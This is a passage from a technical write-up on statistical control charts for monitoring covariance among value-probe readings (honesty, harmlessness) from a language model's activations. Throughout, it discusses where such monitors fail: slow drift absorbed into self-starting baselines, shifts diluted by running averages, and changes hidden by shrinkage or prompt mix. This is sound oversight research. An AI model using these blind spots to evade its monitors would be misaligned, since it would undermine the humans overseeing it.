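and raises an alarm when c_i exceeds an upper limit. Z starts at the identity matrix, so the logarithm is defined from the first conversation. Leaving random variation aside, c eventually reaches the values in the last column of the table: 7.1 for the flip, 2.5 for a lost correlation and 0.64 for a correlation of 0.95. With ω = 0.1, it reaches 1.9 five conversations after a flip, but takes about 20 conversations to reach 0.4 when the correlation rises to 0.95.

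Random variation matters more as the number of readings grows. Even when nothing has changed, Z never equals the identity matrix, and random variation alone keeps c at about 0.16 for two readings and roughly 3 to 4 for ten (again at ω = 0.1). A rise of 0.64 therefore stands out with two readings but not with ten, so an operator with ten readings needs a smaller weight to detect the same change in a pair.

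In 2017, Huwang and colleagues proposed an alternative based on an index of dissimilarity, the average of ((d − 1)/(d + 1))² over the variance ratios d. A ninefold rise in a ratio therefore counts the same as a fall to one ninth. The index is 0.26 for a lost correlation and 0.18 for a correlation of 0.95, whereas the corresponding MEWMC values differ by a factor of four. This balance is attractive if the main worry is that two value readings will merge, although random variation also affects the index.

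Healy's CUSUM for covariance accumulates T² values, subtracting a constant from each. He derived it for a change that multiplies the whole matrix by a factor C and leaves the correlations unchanged. For p readings the constant is p ln(C) × C/(C − 1), which is 2.8 for two readings and a doubling of the variances. A lost correlation also raises the mean of T², enough that the total would grow by about 2.8 per conversation, but a correlation of 0.95 would not make it grow. The Wilks' ratio chart of Mason, Chou and Young is presented as a covariance chart, but for single observations it plots a decreasing function of T², so with matching limits it alarms at exactly the same points as a T² chart.

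*Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?* (Ajadi and Zwetsloot, 2019) compared Huwang, Yeh and Wu's chart with several charts for grouped data in simulation, and found that using single observations led to faster detection of lasting changes. Ebadi and colleagues report that the same study recommends overlapping groups for operators who do use groups. The faster detection favours MEWMS or MEWMC for live conversations. A fixed panel of prompts produces one batch for each version of the model, which suits Alt's chart.

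### Mean shifts that resemble covariance shifts

All these running matrices use deviations from the baseline mean, so a change in the mean also affects Z and can trigger an alarm even when the covariance hasn't changed. Suppose average honesty rises by one standard deviation, average harmlessness falls by one, and the covariance stays the same. The MEWMC statistic then settles at 10 − ln 11 = 7.6, which is higher than after a complete reversal of the correlation.

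Hawkins and Maboudou-Tchao intended MEWMC to run alongside a MEWMA chart for the mean. Together the charts cover both kinds of change but don't reliably distinguish them, because the mean shift just described would trigger both. Ebadi and colleagues call such alarms misleading signals and note that researchers have worked out their probability for only a few combinations of charts.

Huwang, Yeh and Wu's MEWMV chart (V for variance) addresses the problem by subtracting a running estimate of the current mean from each whitened vector before squaring. In their reviews, Ebadi and colleagues describe the chart as insensitive to mean shifts, while Ajadi and colleagues describe it as a chart for means and covariances together. The formula mostly supports Ebadi and colleagues. The statistic rises just after a mean shift because the running estimate lags behind, but the effect fades as the estimate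 catches up. The subtraction loses some sensitivity, since Ajadi and colleagues report that MEWMS outperformed MEWMV in Huwang, Yeh and Wu's own comparisons.

Zhang and Chang (2008) built a pair of charts to separate shifts in the mean from shifts in the covariance. One is a MEWMA chart that keeps re-estimating the covariance matrix, so a change in covariance does not look like a change in the mean. The other measures how far each observation lies from the average of the most recent ones, so a lasting change in the mean soon stops affecting it. For a value monitor, separate alarms are more useful than a single combined one, but this design relies on a covariance estimate that a drifting model could gradually shift.

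Khoo and Quah's chart uses only the difference between consecutive observations, so a sudden, lasting shift in the mean affects only one plotted point. But the control limit assumes that consecutive observations are independent, and readings from consecutive turns of a conversation are not independent.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2010) instead combine the mean and the covariance in one likelihood-ratio chart. According to Ajadi and colleagues, this chart outperforms MEWMC only for mean shifts. Reynolds and Cho's scheme combines a MEWMA chart with charts of each reading's squared deviations. Squares don't change when a reading's sign is reversed, so in the two-reading example the squared-deviation charts would not detect the flip.

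### When only a few relationships change

Ten readings have 55 variances and covariances, and a change might affect only one of them. A statistic that sums all 55 deviations then includes noise from the 54 that didn't change. Several charts try to reduce this noise by assuming that the change is sparse, meaning that it affects few entries of the covariance matrix.

One approach estimates the new covariance matrix with a penalty on departures from the baseline. Yeh, Li and Wang's LMEWMC chart (the L stands for LASSO, the name of this kind of penalty) looks for the inverse covariance matrix Ω that minimises

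`tr(ΩZ) − ln|Ω| + ρ × (sum of the absolute entries of Ω − I)`

The first two terms favour a close fit to the running matrix Z. The last penalises every departure from the identity matrix, with weight ρ, so entries with only weak evidence of change stay exactly at their baseline values. The chart plots how much better the fitted matrix fits Z than the identity matrix does. An earlier version, the penalised likelihood ratio (PLR) chart, shrinks entries towards zero instead and needs batches much larger than the number of readings. Its simulations used 50 observations per batch.

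The penalty ρ has to be set in advance. A high penalty helps the chart detect a few large changes but hides many small ones, and a low penalty does the reverse. In response, *An adaptive thresholding-based process variability monitoring* by Abdella and colleagues (2019) proposes a chart called ALT-norm, which is meant to perform reasonably well for many patterns of change. *Control charts for variability monitoring in high-dimensional processes* by Kim and colleagues (2019) drops the assumption of sparsity. It uses a ridge penalty that pulls all entries towards a reference value without fixing any at that value, and the method works for batches smaller than the number of readings.

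Shen, Tsung and Zou's MaxNorm chart avoids the penalty. It computes the overall size of the entries in Z − I and the largest single entry, standardises both and plots whichever is greater. Combining them is useful because a sum of squares is powerful when there are many small differences and a maximum is better when there are a few large ones, as Wang and Zwetsloot (2021) explain for means in *A Change-Point Based Control Chart for Detecting Sparse Changes*. Their own chart uses only the maximum. In simulations with 20 to 100 variables, of which 10 or 25 percent shifted, it rarely detected shifts smaller than 1.5, so a maximum helps to find a change in a few variables only if that change is large.

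Whitening complicates the assumption of sparsity. According to Ebadi and colleagues, Abdella and colleagues pointed out that a change in a few entries of the original covariance matrix can become a change in many entries of the whitened one. In the two-reading example, if the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, only the covariance changes in the original matrix. After whitening with the symmetric matrix Σ₀^(−1/2), both variances rise from 1 to 2.8 and the covariance falls from 0 to −2.2, so all three distinct entries change.

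How much this matters depends on the baseline. If every pair among ten readings has a correlation of 0.5 and one pair's correlation falls to zero, all 55 entries differ from their baseline values after the same kind of whitening. The pair's own covariance changes by −0.87 and its two variances by 0.13 each, but none of the other 52 entries changes by more than 0.06. The change is no longer strictly sparse, but a chart of the largest entry would still detect it.

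Whitening also isn't unique, because many matrices A satisfy AΣ₀A' = I. The choice of A doesn't affect MEWMS or MEWMC, because the trace, determinant and eigenvalues of Z are the same for every such A. It does change the individual entries of Z, so MaxNorm and LMEWMC can give different results. ALT-norm and the ridge chart avoid this problem by not whitening the data, and Fan and colleagues' 2017 eigenvalue chart avoids it by applying a MaxNorm-like rule to the eigenvalues of Z − I.

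Li and Tsung's MVP chart (2019) is designed for large numbers of variables. It combines a running covariance matrix with a test statistic by Ledoit and Wolf that still works when there are more variables than observations, and it has no penalty to tune.

### What the simulations compared

The two reviews summarise many simulation studies. Most used normally distributed data and a baseline that the chart knew exactly.

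| Chart | Number of readings simulated | Reported comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MEWMS | 2, 3 | Slower than later variants based on other norms, except when only correlations change |
| MEWMC | 5, 10 | Faster than a penalised chart without memory when only correlations change |
| Dissimilarity index | 5, 10, 20 | Better than MEWMC in most cases |
| LMEWMC | 5, 10, 20 | Results depend strongly on the penalty |
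| MaxNorm | 5, 10, 30 | Effective when few entries change, with no penalty to choose |
| Eigenvalue chart | 5, 10 | Better than MaxNorm for changes in correlation |
| Ridge chart | 10 (batches of 5 and 10) | Better than PLR |
| MVP | 5, 10, 20, 30 | Better than MaxNorm, LMEWMC and PLR for changes in variance, worse for changes in covariance unless there are many readings |

The charts' rankings often change when only correlations shift, which is the case that matters most here, and MVP is the clearest example. MVP does well with many variables and with changes in variance, but a monitor of seven or ten value readings has few variables and already has separate charts that respond to variances. The eigenvalue chart's advantage over MaxNorm is more relevant, and it held at five and ten readings, about the size of a typical set of value probes.

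These rankings are weak evidence for choosing between charts that perform similarly. The reviews report which chart won but not the average run lengths, and most of the comparisons come from the paper that introduced the winning chart. Hawkins and Maboudou-Tchao, for example, describe their own chart as generally outperforming the existing ones. A chart can also signal quickly because its control limit is too tight. The variants that beat MEWMS in the first row come from Memar and Niaki, and Hwang later found that their charts produced many false alarms. Ebadi and colleagues accordingly ask for more comparisons to help practitioners choose.

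Value monitors would also need to detect shifts that appear and then disappear, but Ajadi and colleagues found no covariance chart for them. A model whose honesty and harmlessness readings separate only during one type of conversation would produce such shifts in live traffic, and a slow running average could dilute them too much to trigger an alarm.

### One pair, one block or every reading

The best chart depends on how widely a change spreads through the readings. For the example of ten readings with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the table shows how far three summaries of Z eventually rise or fall at ω = 0.1, in units of each summary's baseline standard deviation. MEWMS plots one of these, the trace, and MaxNorm uses versions of the other two.

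| Change | Trace | Sum of all squared deviations | Largest single deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair's correlation falls to 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Four readings lose their correlation with the other six | 4.3 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Every correlation falls to 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The trace is almost useless for detecting a change in a single pair. The difference between the two readings varies twice as much as before, but their sum, after subtracting what the other eight readings predict, has less than a fifth of its old variance. These changes nearly cancel in the mean of T², which rises only from 10 to 10.2. MaxNorm and LMEWMC suit this case best, if whitening has not spread the change too widely. If the operator already knows which pair matters, a chart of those two readings alone is even better because the other eight add no noise.

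When a block of readings separates from the rest, many entries change by a moderate amount, and a statistic that adds them up is much more powerful than one that uses only the largest. MEWMC therefore suits this case well, and its statistic rises by 3.2, compared with 1.2 for the single pair. The eigenvalue chart is a reasonable alternative, because a block that moves together shows up in a few large eigenvalues.

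MEWMS does well when all the correlations weaken, because many combinations of readings vary slightly more and their contributions to T² add up. MEWMC rises by only 0.64 in this case and would need a small weight. If all the readings instead became more alike, most of these contributions would be negative, and the operator would need MEWMC, the dissimilarity index or a MEWMS chart with a properly calculated lower limit.

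Nobody monitoring a language model knows beforehand which of these changes will occur, so a sensible default is to apply MEWMC and MaxNorm to the same running matrix, add a MEWMA chart for the means, and widen all three limits until the combined false-alarm rate is acceptable.

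## How much baseline data the charts need and which assumptions value readings break

Outside simulations, an operator has to estimate the baseline mean and covariance matrix from a finite sample, and the amount to estimate grows quickly with the number of readings. A covariance matrix for p readings has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 28 for 7 readings, 55 for 10 and 2,211 for 66. The usual control limits also assume that the observations are independent, follow a normal distribution and come from one stable process, and readings from a language model can break all three assumptions.

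### Estimated control limits

T² divides by the baseline variance in every direction. In a small sample, some combinations of readings happen to vary less than they normally do, and T² then exaggerates later departures along them. With ten readings and 50 baseline observations, the mean T² of an unchanged process is about 13 instead of 10, so the limit has to rise too. For m baseline observations, Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, give the limit for single observations as

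`limit = p(m + 1)(m − 1)/(m² − mp) × F`

Here F is the value that an F-distributed variable with p and m − p degrees of freedom exceeds with probability equal to the chosen false-alarm rate. For ten readings, 50 observations and a rate of 0.27 percent, the limit is 12.495 × 3.402 = 42.5. The chi-squared limit, which treats the estimates as exact, is only 26.9.

| Baseline observations | Correct limit for ten readings | False alarms if the operator uses 26.9 |
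|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.5 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 33 | 1.3% |
| 500 | 28 | 0.4% |
| Parameters known exactly | 26.9 | 0.27% |

With 50 baseline observations, the chi-squared limit produces a false alarm about once in 24 points instead of once in 370. The correct limit prevents the extra false alarms but makes the chart less sensitive. If the means shift by a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20, a chart with known parameters signals at about 60 percent of points, while one built from 50 observations signals at about 35 percent.

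The F-based limit achieves its intended false-alarm rate only on average over all possible baseline samples. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves for one multivariate chart that each baseline sample has its own false-alarm rate. Suppose half of all possible samples give a rate of 0.1 percent and the other half 0.44 percent. The average rate is still 0.27 percent, and the average run length is 614, which looks better than the intended 370. Yet half of the operators get a false alarm every 227 points on average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore describes an additional criterion, which limits the share of possible baselines that lead to an unacceptably short run length. Saleh and Mahmoud (2017), in *Accounting for phase I sampling variability*, take a similar approach and assess MEWMA charts by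 how much the run length varies between baseline samples.

Recommended baseline sizes vary widely. For charts of a single variable, the same review gives about 300 observations for uncorrected limits and about 40 for corrected ones. For a T² chart of two variables, Vanhatalo and Kulahci needed at least 1,000 observations to reach the nominal run length of 370, although they considered 500 close enough for their study. Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon (2005), in *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated*, provide corrected limits for small baselines. They also prove that the run length of an unchanged process doesn't depend on its true mean or covariance. If the real readings are independent and normal, an operator can therefore find the right limit by simulating independent standard normal readings.

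*Controlling the EWMA S2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) widened the limits of a single-variable variance chart so that the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 points was 25 percent. The wider limits slowed detection, and very early false alarms were still more likely with smaller baselines.

Charts that combine new readings with past ones, such as MEWMA charts, need more baseline data because averaging reduces the noise in new readings but not the error in the baseline mean. With ten readings per conversation and 50 baseline conversations, the estimated mean is off by an average squared distance of 0.2. This hardly affects a T² chart of single conversations, but in a MEWMA chart with λ = 0.1 it counts 19 times as much, equivalent to a squared distance of 3.8. Some MEWMA designs need more than 2,500 baseline samples to perform as intended.

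Ebadi and colleagues note that few studies have examined estimation error in covariance charts. Alt's likelihood-ratio expression gives a rough measure of this error. By this measure, the estimated matrix differs from the true one on average by about the number of distinct entries in the matrix divided by the number of observations, or p(p + 1)/(2m).

| Readings | Distinct entries | Observations for an average error of 0.1 |
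|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28 | 280 |
| 10 | 55 | 550 |
| 66 | 2,211 | 22,000 |

This error stays in a MEWMC chart permanently, because the chart whitens every new reading vector with the estimated matrix. With ten readings and 50 observations, the error is about 1.7, which is higher than the approximation gives. It is also larger than the rise of 0.64 caused by increasing the correlation between honesty and harmlessness from 0.8 to 0.95.

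### Shrinkage, robust estimates and self-starting charts

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, named after Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, makes the estimated matrix more stable by mixing it with a much simpler one:

`S* = (1 − a)S + a v I`

S is the sample covariance matrix, v is the average variance of the readings, and I is the identity matrix. The method uses the data to estimate the weight a, between 0 and 1, that minimises the expected squared error. The weight is usually large when the sample is small and approaches zero as the sample grows. When a is above zero, S* has an inverse even if there are fewer observations than readings, so an operator could compute T² for 66 readings from 50 conversations.

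The method pulls every correlation towards zero, and a T² chart depends on strong correlations to detect joint shifts. For two readings with a correlation of 0.8, a weight of 0.2 lowers the estimated correlation to 0.64 and raises the estimated variance of their difference from 0.4 to 0.72. If the operator resets the limit to keep one false alarm in 370 points and the correlation then vanishes, the chart signals at 6 percent of points, compared with 13 percent without the method. The usual formulas also no longer give the correct limit, so the operator has to find it by simulation or resampling.

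Robust estimates reduce the effect of contamination in the baseline, such as conversations in which users had manipulated the model. Ebadi and colleagues describe two common methods. The minimum covariance determinant uses the subset of a fixed size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and the minimum volume ellipsoid uses the smallest ellipsoid that covers at least half of the observations. Both prevent a few extreme conversations from inflating the baseline variances and hiding later changes. But an estimate that uses only 25 of 50 clean observations has much more sampling error, which requires wider limits. Reweighted versions recover some of the lost precision by readmitting observations close to the robust centre.

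A self-starting chart needs no separate baseline period. It compares each new reading vector with estimates from all the earlier ones and then updates the estimates. This would suit a newly released model, but the chart can absorb into its estimates a change that it doesn't detect quickly, especially a slow drift. If a correlation of 0.8 vanishes after 50 conversations, the running estimate is down to about 0.4 after another 50, and the new behaviour looks increasingly normal.

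Change-point charts avoid a fixed baseline by splitting the recent data at every possible point and comparing the two parts. Wang and Zwetsloot's chart needs only six observations to start, three on each side of the split. However, it compares means, and three reading vectors would provide almost no information about 55 variances and covariances.

### Tokens and turns are not independent

A thousand tokens from one conversation contain far less information than a thousand tokens from separate conversations. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations at the 500 preceding tokens could explain up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's activation. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found that correlations between positions fade more slowly in deeper layers. A probe on a deep layer may therefore give fewer effectively independent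 readings from the same text than a probe on an early one. Both results are for whole activations, and a single value reading could fluctuate faster or slower.

Martorell and Bianchi found a median correlation of 0.50 between readings from consecutive assistant messages. If the correlation halves with every further turn, 300 turns determine the mean roughly as precisely as 100 independent observations would, and the variances and covariances roughly as precisely as 180 would. An operator who enters 300 in the formula for the T² limit will therefore set the limit too low.

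The effect of autocorrelation on false alarms depends heavily on how the operator estimates the covariance. Vanhatalo and Kulahci simulated five variables in which each value kept half of the previous value's deviation from the mean. They built T² charts from 500 baseline observations, with a nominal run length of 370 observations before a false alarm. The actual run length was 349 with the ordinary sample covariance, but 10 with an estimator that uses differences between successive observations.

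Industrial statisticians have recommended the second estimator because a sudden shift in the baseline barely affects it. But it uses the differences between successive observations, and positive autocorrelation, a positive correlation between a variable and its own earlier values, makes those differences small. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, the estimated covariance is only half the true value, which doubles every T² value and puts about a tenth of normal points over the limit. At 0.95, the second estimator produced an alarm at almost every point, and even the ordinary estimator gave a run length of only 202.

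Averaging turns without accounting for autocorrelation also causes false alarms. With the correlations just described, the average of three turns has 1.8 times the variance it would have if the turns were independent. A T² chart of two readings that ignores this gives a false alarm about once in 25 conversations. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues correct the covariance matrix of the average with a vector autoregressive model, which predicts each observation from earlier ones. This restores the false-alarm rate, but autocorrelated data still contain less information. They simulated charts of three variables, with each sample averaging three observations. A shift of half the model's error standard deviation in every variable took 31 samples to detect without autocorrelation and 154 with a coefficient of 0.7.

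The alternative is to chart the residuals, which are the observations minus the model's predictions. In Vanhatalo and Kulahci's simulations, residual charts had run lengths that stayed close to 370, and they often detected a shift in one variable fastest. They did worse when two variables shifted together. In one case, a shift of one standard deviation in both took 240 points to detect from the residuals and 97 from the raw data. After the first shifted observation, the model predicts most of the shift, so little of it remains in the residuals. These results assume a perfectly known model, so charts based on a fitted model would probably do worse.

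Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that their corrected chart consistently outperformed residual charts. They assumed that the gaps between samples were long enough to make the samples independent, whereas Vanhatalo and Kulahci charted every observation in sequence. Separate conversations are closer to the widely spaced samples. For charts of principal components, Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) found that autocorrelation can lower the false-alarm rate instead of raising it, and can delay detection.

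The simplest way to avoid dependence between value readings within a conversation is to take one reading vector per conversation, at a fixed position because correlations vary with position. The chart then can't detect a shift until the conversation reaches that position, and readings from conversations with the same user remain dependent.

### Readings that are not normal

Extreme readings may be more common than a normal distribution implies. Suppose two readings have the same variances and correlation as before but follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. T² then exceeds the limit of 11.83 at 1.8 percent of points even when nothing has changed.

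Rank-based charts avoid this problem by comparing new observations directly with the baseline sample. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) charts embeddings, the internal vectors a network computes for its inputs. It measures each embedding's depth, or how central it is in the baseline sample. Halfspace depth, for example, is the smallest share of baseline points on one side of any plane through the new point. The chart then ranks that depth among the depths of the baseline points.

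Ranks require a large reference sample. With 50 reference points, an unchanged process produces the most extreme rank once in 51 observations on average, so a false alarm rate of one in 370 requires at least 369 reference points. The method is also designed to detect shifts in location and increases in scale, so, like T², it will tend to miss value readings that become more similar.

Sign-based charts are better suited to changes in correlation. Liang and colleagues' SMaxNorm chart, which Ebadi and colleagues describe, whitens each reading vector and divides it by its length, leaving only its direction. An extreme conversation then counts no more than any other. If the correlation between honesty and harmlessness falls from 0.8 to 0, the share of the squared length along their difference rises from 50 to 75 percent on average. If the correlation instead rises to 0.95, that share falls to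 about 32 percent. The chart can't detect an equal increase in all variances, because every direction remains as likely as before, but separate charts can detect it. Under heavy-tailed distributions, SMaxNorm was more sensitive than MaxNorm and LMEWMC.

Sign-based charts still need enough baseline data. Dovoedo and Chakraborti's *Effect of Phase I Sample Size* found that a multivariate EWMA chart of signs gave many more false alarms than intended when the baseline was small. SMaxNorm's false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for elliptical distributions, whose contours are ellipses like those of the normal distribution. Value readings from a mixture of different kinds of prompts usually don't have an elliptical distribution.

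Bootstrap limits make no assumption about the shape of the readings' distribution. The operator repeatedly draws reading vectors from the baseline with replacement, runs the chart on them and sets the limit from the results. This works with any of the covariance charts, but it can't generate extremes that the baseline doesn't contain. With 1,000 baseline conversations, a limit with a false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent depends on only the two or three most extreme. If a conversation contributes several turns, the operator should resample whole conversations, because resampling turns individually would destroy their autocorrelation.

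### When the mix of prompts changes

Even with independent readings and a correct limit, a covariance chart can raise an alarm because users have started asking about different topics. Suppose there are two classes of prompts, such as medical and coding questions. Within each class, the honesty and harmlessness readings are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Their means are (1, 1) in one class and (−1, −1) in the other.

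If a share q of the prompts belongs to the first class, the difference between the class means adds 4q(1 − q) to both variances and to the covariance. The pooled correlation is therefore

`4q(1 − q) / (1 + 4q(1 − q))`

The correlation is 1/2 = 0.50 for a 50/50 mix and 0.36/1.36 = 0.26 for a 90/10 mix, so it almost halves even though the model has not changed.

T² and MEWMC do not react here because they measure deviations from the baseline mean, (0, 0). The two classes are mirror images around that point, so replacing one with the other leaves the distribution of squares and products of the deviations unchanged. Alt's chart does react because it measures deviations from the mean of the current batch. For batches of 100 conversations, its statistic averages about 16, above the limit of 14.2. A chart of batch means would almost certainly raise an alarm too, since both means have risen from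 0 to 0.8.

Changes in the mix can still affect T² and MEWMC. If the baseline has a 90/10 mix and live traffic moves to 50/50, the symmetry is gone and the mean of T² rises from 2 to 3.5. A robust baseline can make this worse by treating the smaller class as contamination. If the estimate describes only the larger class, a T² chart will raise an alarm on about a third of the smaller class's conversations, even though they are normal.

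A fixed set of prompts removes the problem but makes the control limits harder to choose. When the operator takes readings at the last token of each prompt, an unchanged model returns the same values every time, apart from rounding. The readings then differ only between prompts, and those differences don't show how much a harmless update typically shifts the readings. To learn that, the operator needs several updates known to be harmless, and possibly new ones after a change in the training method. Few operators will have enough versions to estimate the 55 variances and covariances of these shifts.

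Separate charts for each class work on live traffic. In the example, the readings stay uncorrelated within each class, whatever the mix. The overall false-alarm rate doesn't increase, because each conversation goes to only one chart. But every class needs its own baseline, so ten classes with 550 conversations each require 5,500. Detection is also slower, because a chart that receives a tenth of the traffic collects the same evidence only after about ten times as many conversations overall.

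Classification errors are another weakness. Malinovskaya and colleagues use a separate reference sample for each class and assign new inputs by the network's own prediction. They point out that a misclassified input can look like a real change in the data. There is also no suitable chart for inputs from a class absent from the baseline, such as the harmless Swahili text that triggered false alarms in one activation detector.

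Adjusting for topic needs less data than keeping separate charts. The operator estimates how the mean of each reading depends on the topic, subtracts that mean and charts the remainder. In the example, this leaves the same uncorrelated readings in both mixes. The adjustment fails if the correlation between readings also differs by topic. If the correlation is 0.8 within one topic and zero within the other, the adjusted readings have a correlation of 0.40 in a 50/50 mix and 0.72 when the first topic makes up 90 percent of prompts. Separate charts are therefore safer for common topics, while adjustment is more practical for topics too rare to support a baseline of their own.

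## How contribution plots assign blame, and how to find a changed relationship

Each of these charts raises an alarm when a single statistic exceeds its limit. Before acting, an operator will want to know which readings raised that statistic. The usual tool is the contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the statistic among the readings so that the operator can examine the tallest bars first. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, describe it as by far the most popular way to look for the cause of an alarm, partly because it needs no data from past faults.

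### Three ways to divide one statistic

Write x for a reading vector after subtracting the baseline means. T² and SPE then have the same form, x'Mx. For T² on all the readings, M is the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹, and for SPE it is the matrix that projects x onto the discarded components. Most terms of x'Mx multiply two different readings together, so there is no unique way to give each reading its own share. Three formulas are common:

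`complete decomposition: CD_i = [(M^½ x)_i]²`

`partial decomposition: PD_i = x_i × (Mx)_i`

`reconstruction-based contribution: RB_i = [(Mx)_i]² / m_ii`

Here M^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is M, and m_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of M. For T², complete decomposition whitens the readings and squares each whitened coordinate. Partial decomposition multiplies a reading's own deviation by a weighted combination of all the deviations, so a reading at its mean contributes zero, and some contributions can be negative. The reconstruction-based contribution is how much the statistic would fall if the operator replaced reading i with the value that minimizes the statistic. Complete and partial contributions each add up to the alarm statistic, but reconstruction-based contributions generally don't.

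Suppose that standardised readings for honesty, harmlessness and fairness all have pairwise correlations of 0.8. The matrix M then has 3.46 on the diagonal and −1.54 everywhere else. If honesty is f above its mean in one conversation and the other two readings are at their means, T² is 3.46f². Partial decomposition assigns all of it to honesty. Complete decomposition assigns 2.88f² to honesty and 0.29f² to each of the other two, while reconstruction assigns 3.46f² to honesty and 0.68f² to each of the other two.

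Two readings that did not move therefore receive part of the blame. This effect, called smearing, grows with the baseline correlation. Under reconstruction, each unmoved reading gets 20 percent as much blame as honesty when the pairwise correlations are 0.8, but only 5 percent as much when they are 0.3. Smearing happens because M combines all the readings before the formula assigns blame to any one of them. Harmlessness is at its mean, but given the high honesty reading it should have been higher, and the formula attributes that gap to harmlessness.

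Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, give a theoretical argument for partial decomposition. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution to the payoff over all the coalitions it could join. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser treat readings as players and T² as the payoff, and set every reading outside the coalition to its mean. The Shapley values then equal the partial contributions, so partial decomposition is the only division of T² that satisfies three fairness conditions for this game. One condition is that two readings with the same effect in every coalition get the same share. This uniqueness depends on setting the absent readings to their means, and predicting them from the readings in the coalition would give different shares. Shapley values usually require a calculation over every subset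 of players, but here a single matrix product is enough. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) uses the same decomposition for data in which each observation is a set of curves.

### The Mason–Tracy–Young decomposition

The statisticians Robert Mason, Nola Tracy and John Young divided T² by prediction. Their method puts the readings in some order, measures how unusual the first one is by itself, then how unusual the second is given the first, and so on:

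`T² = T²(1) + T²(2 given 1) + T²(3 given 1 and 2) + …`

Each term is a squared prediction error divided by the baseline variance of that error. In the earlier conversation, the honesty reading is 2, the harmlessness reading is −2, the correlation is 0.8 and T² is 40. Honesty alone contributes 2² = 4, which is not unusual. Given that honesty reading, the predicted harmlessness is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the error is −3.6. Its baseline variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the second term is 12.96/0.36 = 36. Almost all of the T² therefore comes from the relationship between the readings. Partial and complete decomposition would instead assign 20 to each reading.

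The terms depend on the order of the readings. In the three-reading case, the order honesty, harmlessness, fairness gives f², 1.78f² and 0.68f², and the reverse order gives 0, 0 and 3.46f². Three readings have six orders and 12 distinct terms, and ten readings have 3.6 million orders and 5,120 distinct terms. An operator can't inspect all of these, but can inspect the ten terms that each compare one reading with its prediction from the other nine. When T² is computed on all the readings, these ten terms are the reconstruction-based contributions.

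### A guarantee for one large fault

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, introduced the reconstruction formula because complete decomposition can give the largest contribution to the wrong variable, however large the fault. They proved that reconstruction avoids this when only one variable, j, departs from its mean. If j departs by f, its contribution is m_jj f², and that of any other variable i is m_ij² f²/m_ii. Since x'Mx is never negative, m_ii m_jj is at least m_ij², so j's contribution is at least as large as any other. Partial decomposition has the same guarantee because it gives every other variable a contribution of zero.

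Complete decomposition fails, for example, when an SPE chart of three variables has a single residual component with weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33. If only the third variable moves, the first gets a contribution almost six times as large as the third's.

In this example, reconstruction gives all three variables the same contribution, which satisfies the guarantee but does not help an operator. Ties like this occur whenever the statistic has only one component. Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017) prove this for T² on one retained component in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*. The earlier SPE chart of honesty and harmlessness discards only their difference, so the two readings always get equal reconstruction-based contributions.

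The guarantee also assumes that the other variables are exactly at their means, or that the fault is so large that their normal variation doesn't matter. Alcala and Qin tested smaller faults on six simulated variables driven by three hidden ones. In each of 2,000 samples, they shifted one randomly chosen variable by 0 to 5 units. SPE detected 78 percent of these faults, and T² on the retained components detected 26 percent. For the faults that SPE detected, the table shows how often the shifted variable had the largest contribution. The combined index is the sum of SPE and T², each divided by its control limit.

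| Contributions to | Complete decomposition | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| T² on the retained components | 46.8% | 57.6% |
| Combined index | 95.3% | 97.9% |

Reconstruction did better in every comparison, but the choice of statistic mattered more. The combined index uses all the components, as T² on the full reading vector does. With only ten readings, an operator has little reason to compute contributions from a subset of components.

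### When several readings move

The guarantee for reconstruction does not extend to two faults. Suppose honesty and harmlessness are both f above their means and fairness is at its mean. The table gives their contributions in that order, in units of f².

| Method | Only honesty moves | Honesty and harmlessness move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete decomposition | 2.88, 0.29, 0.29 | 1.34, 1.34, 1.16 |
| Partial decomposition | 3.46, 0, 0 | 1.92, 1.92, 0 |
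| Reconstruction | 3.46, 0.68, 0.68 | 1.07, 1.07, 2.74 |
| Square of each reading | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Reconstruction assigns the largest contribution to fairness, the only reading that did not move. Since the three readings usually rise and fall together, a single low fairness reading explains this pattern more simply than two high readings elsewhere. We can't rule out that explanation from the numbers alone. Partial decomposition gets this case right, but Van den Kerkhof and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to do so in general when there are two faults either. With less symmetrical correlations, a reading that has moved can even get a negative contribution.

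Their simulation compared the three formulas with a single-variable check, which picks the variables furthest from their means. As in Alcala and Qin's study, three hidden variables drove six measured ones. They estimated the baseline from 2,000 normal samples, then added a fault of 0.1 to 4 units to one or two randomly chosen variables, with 3,000 faulty samples for each fault size. They scored every sample, whether or not a chart would have raised an alarm.

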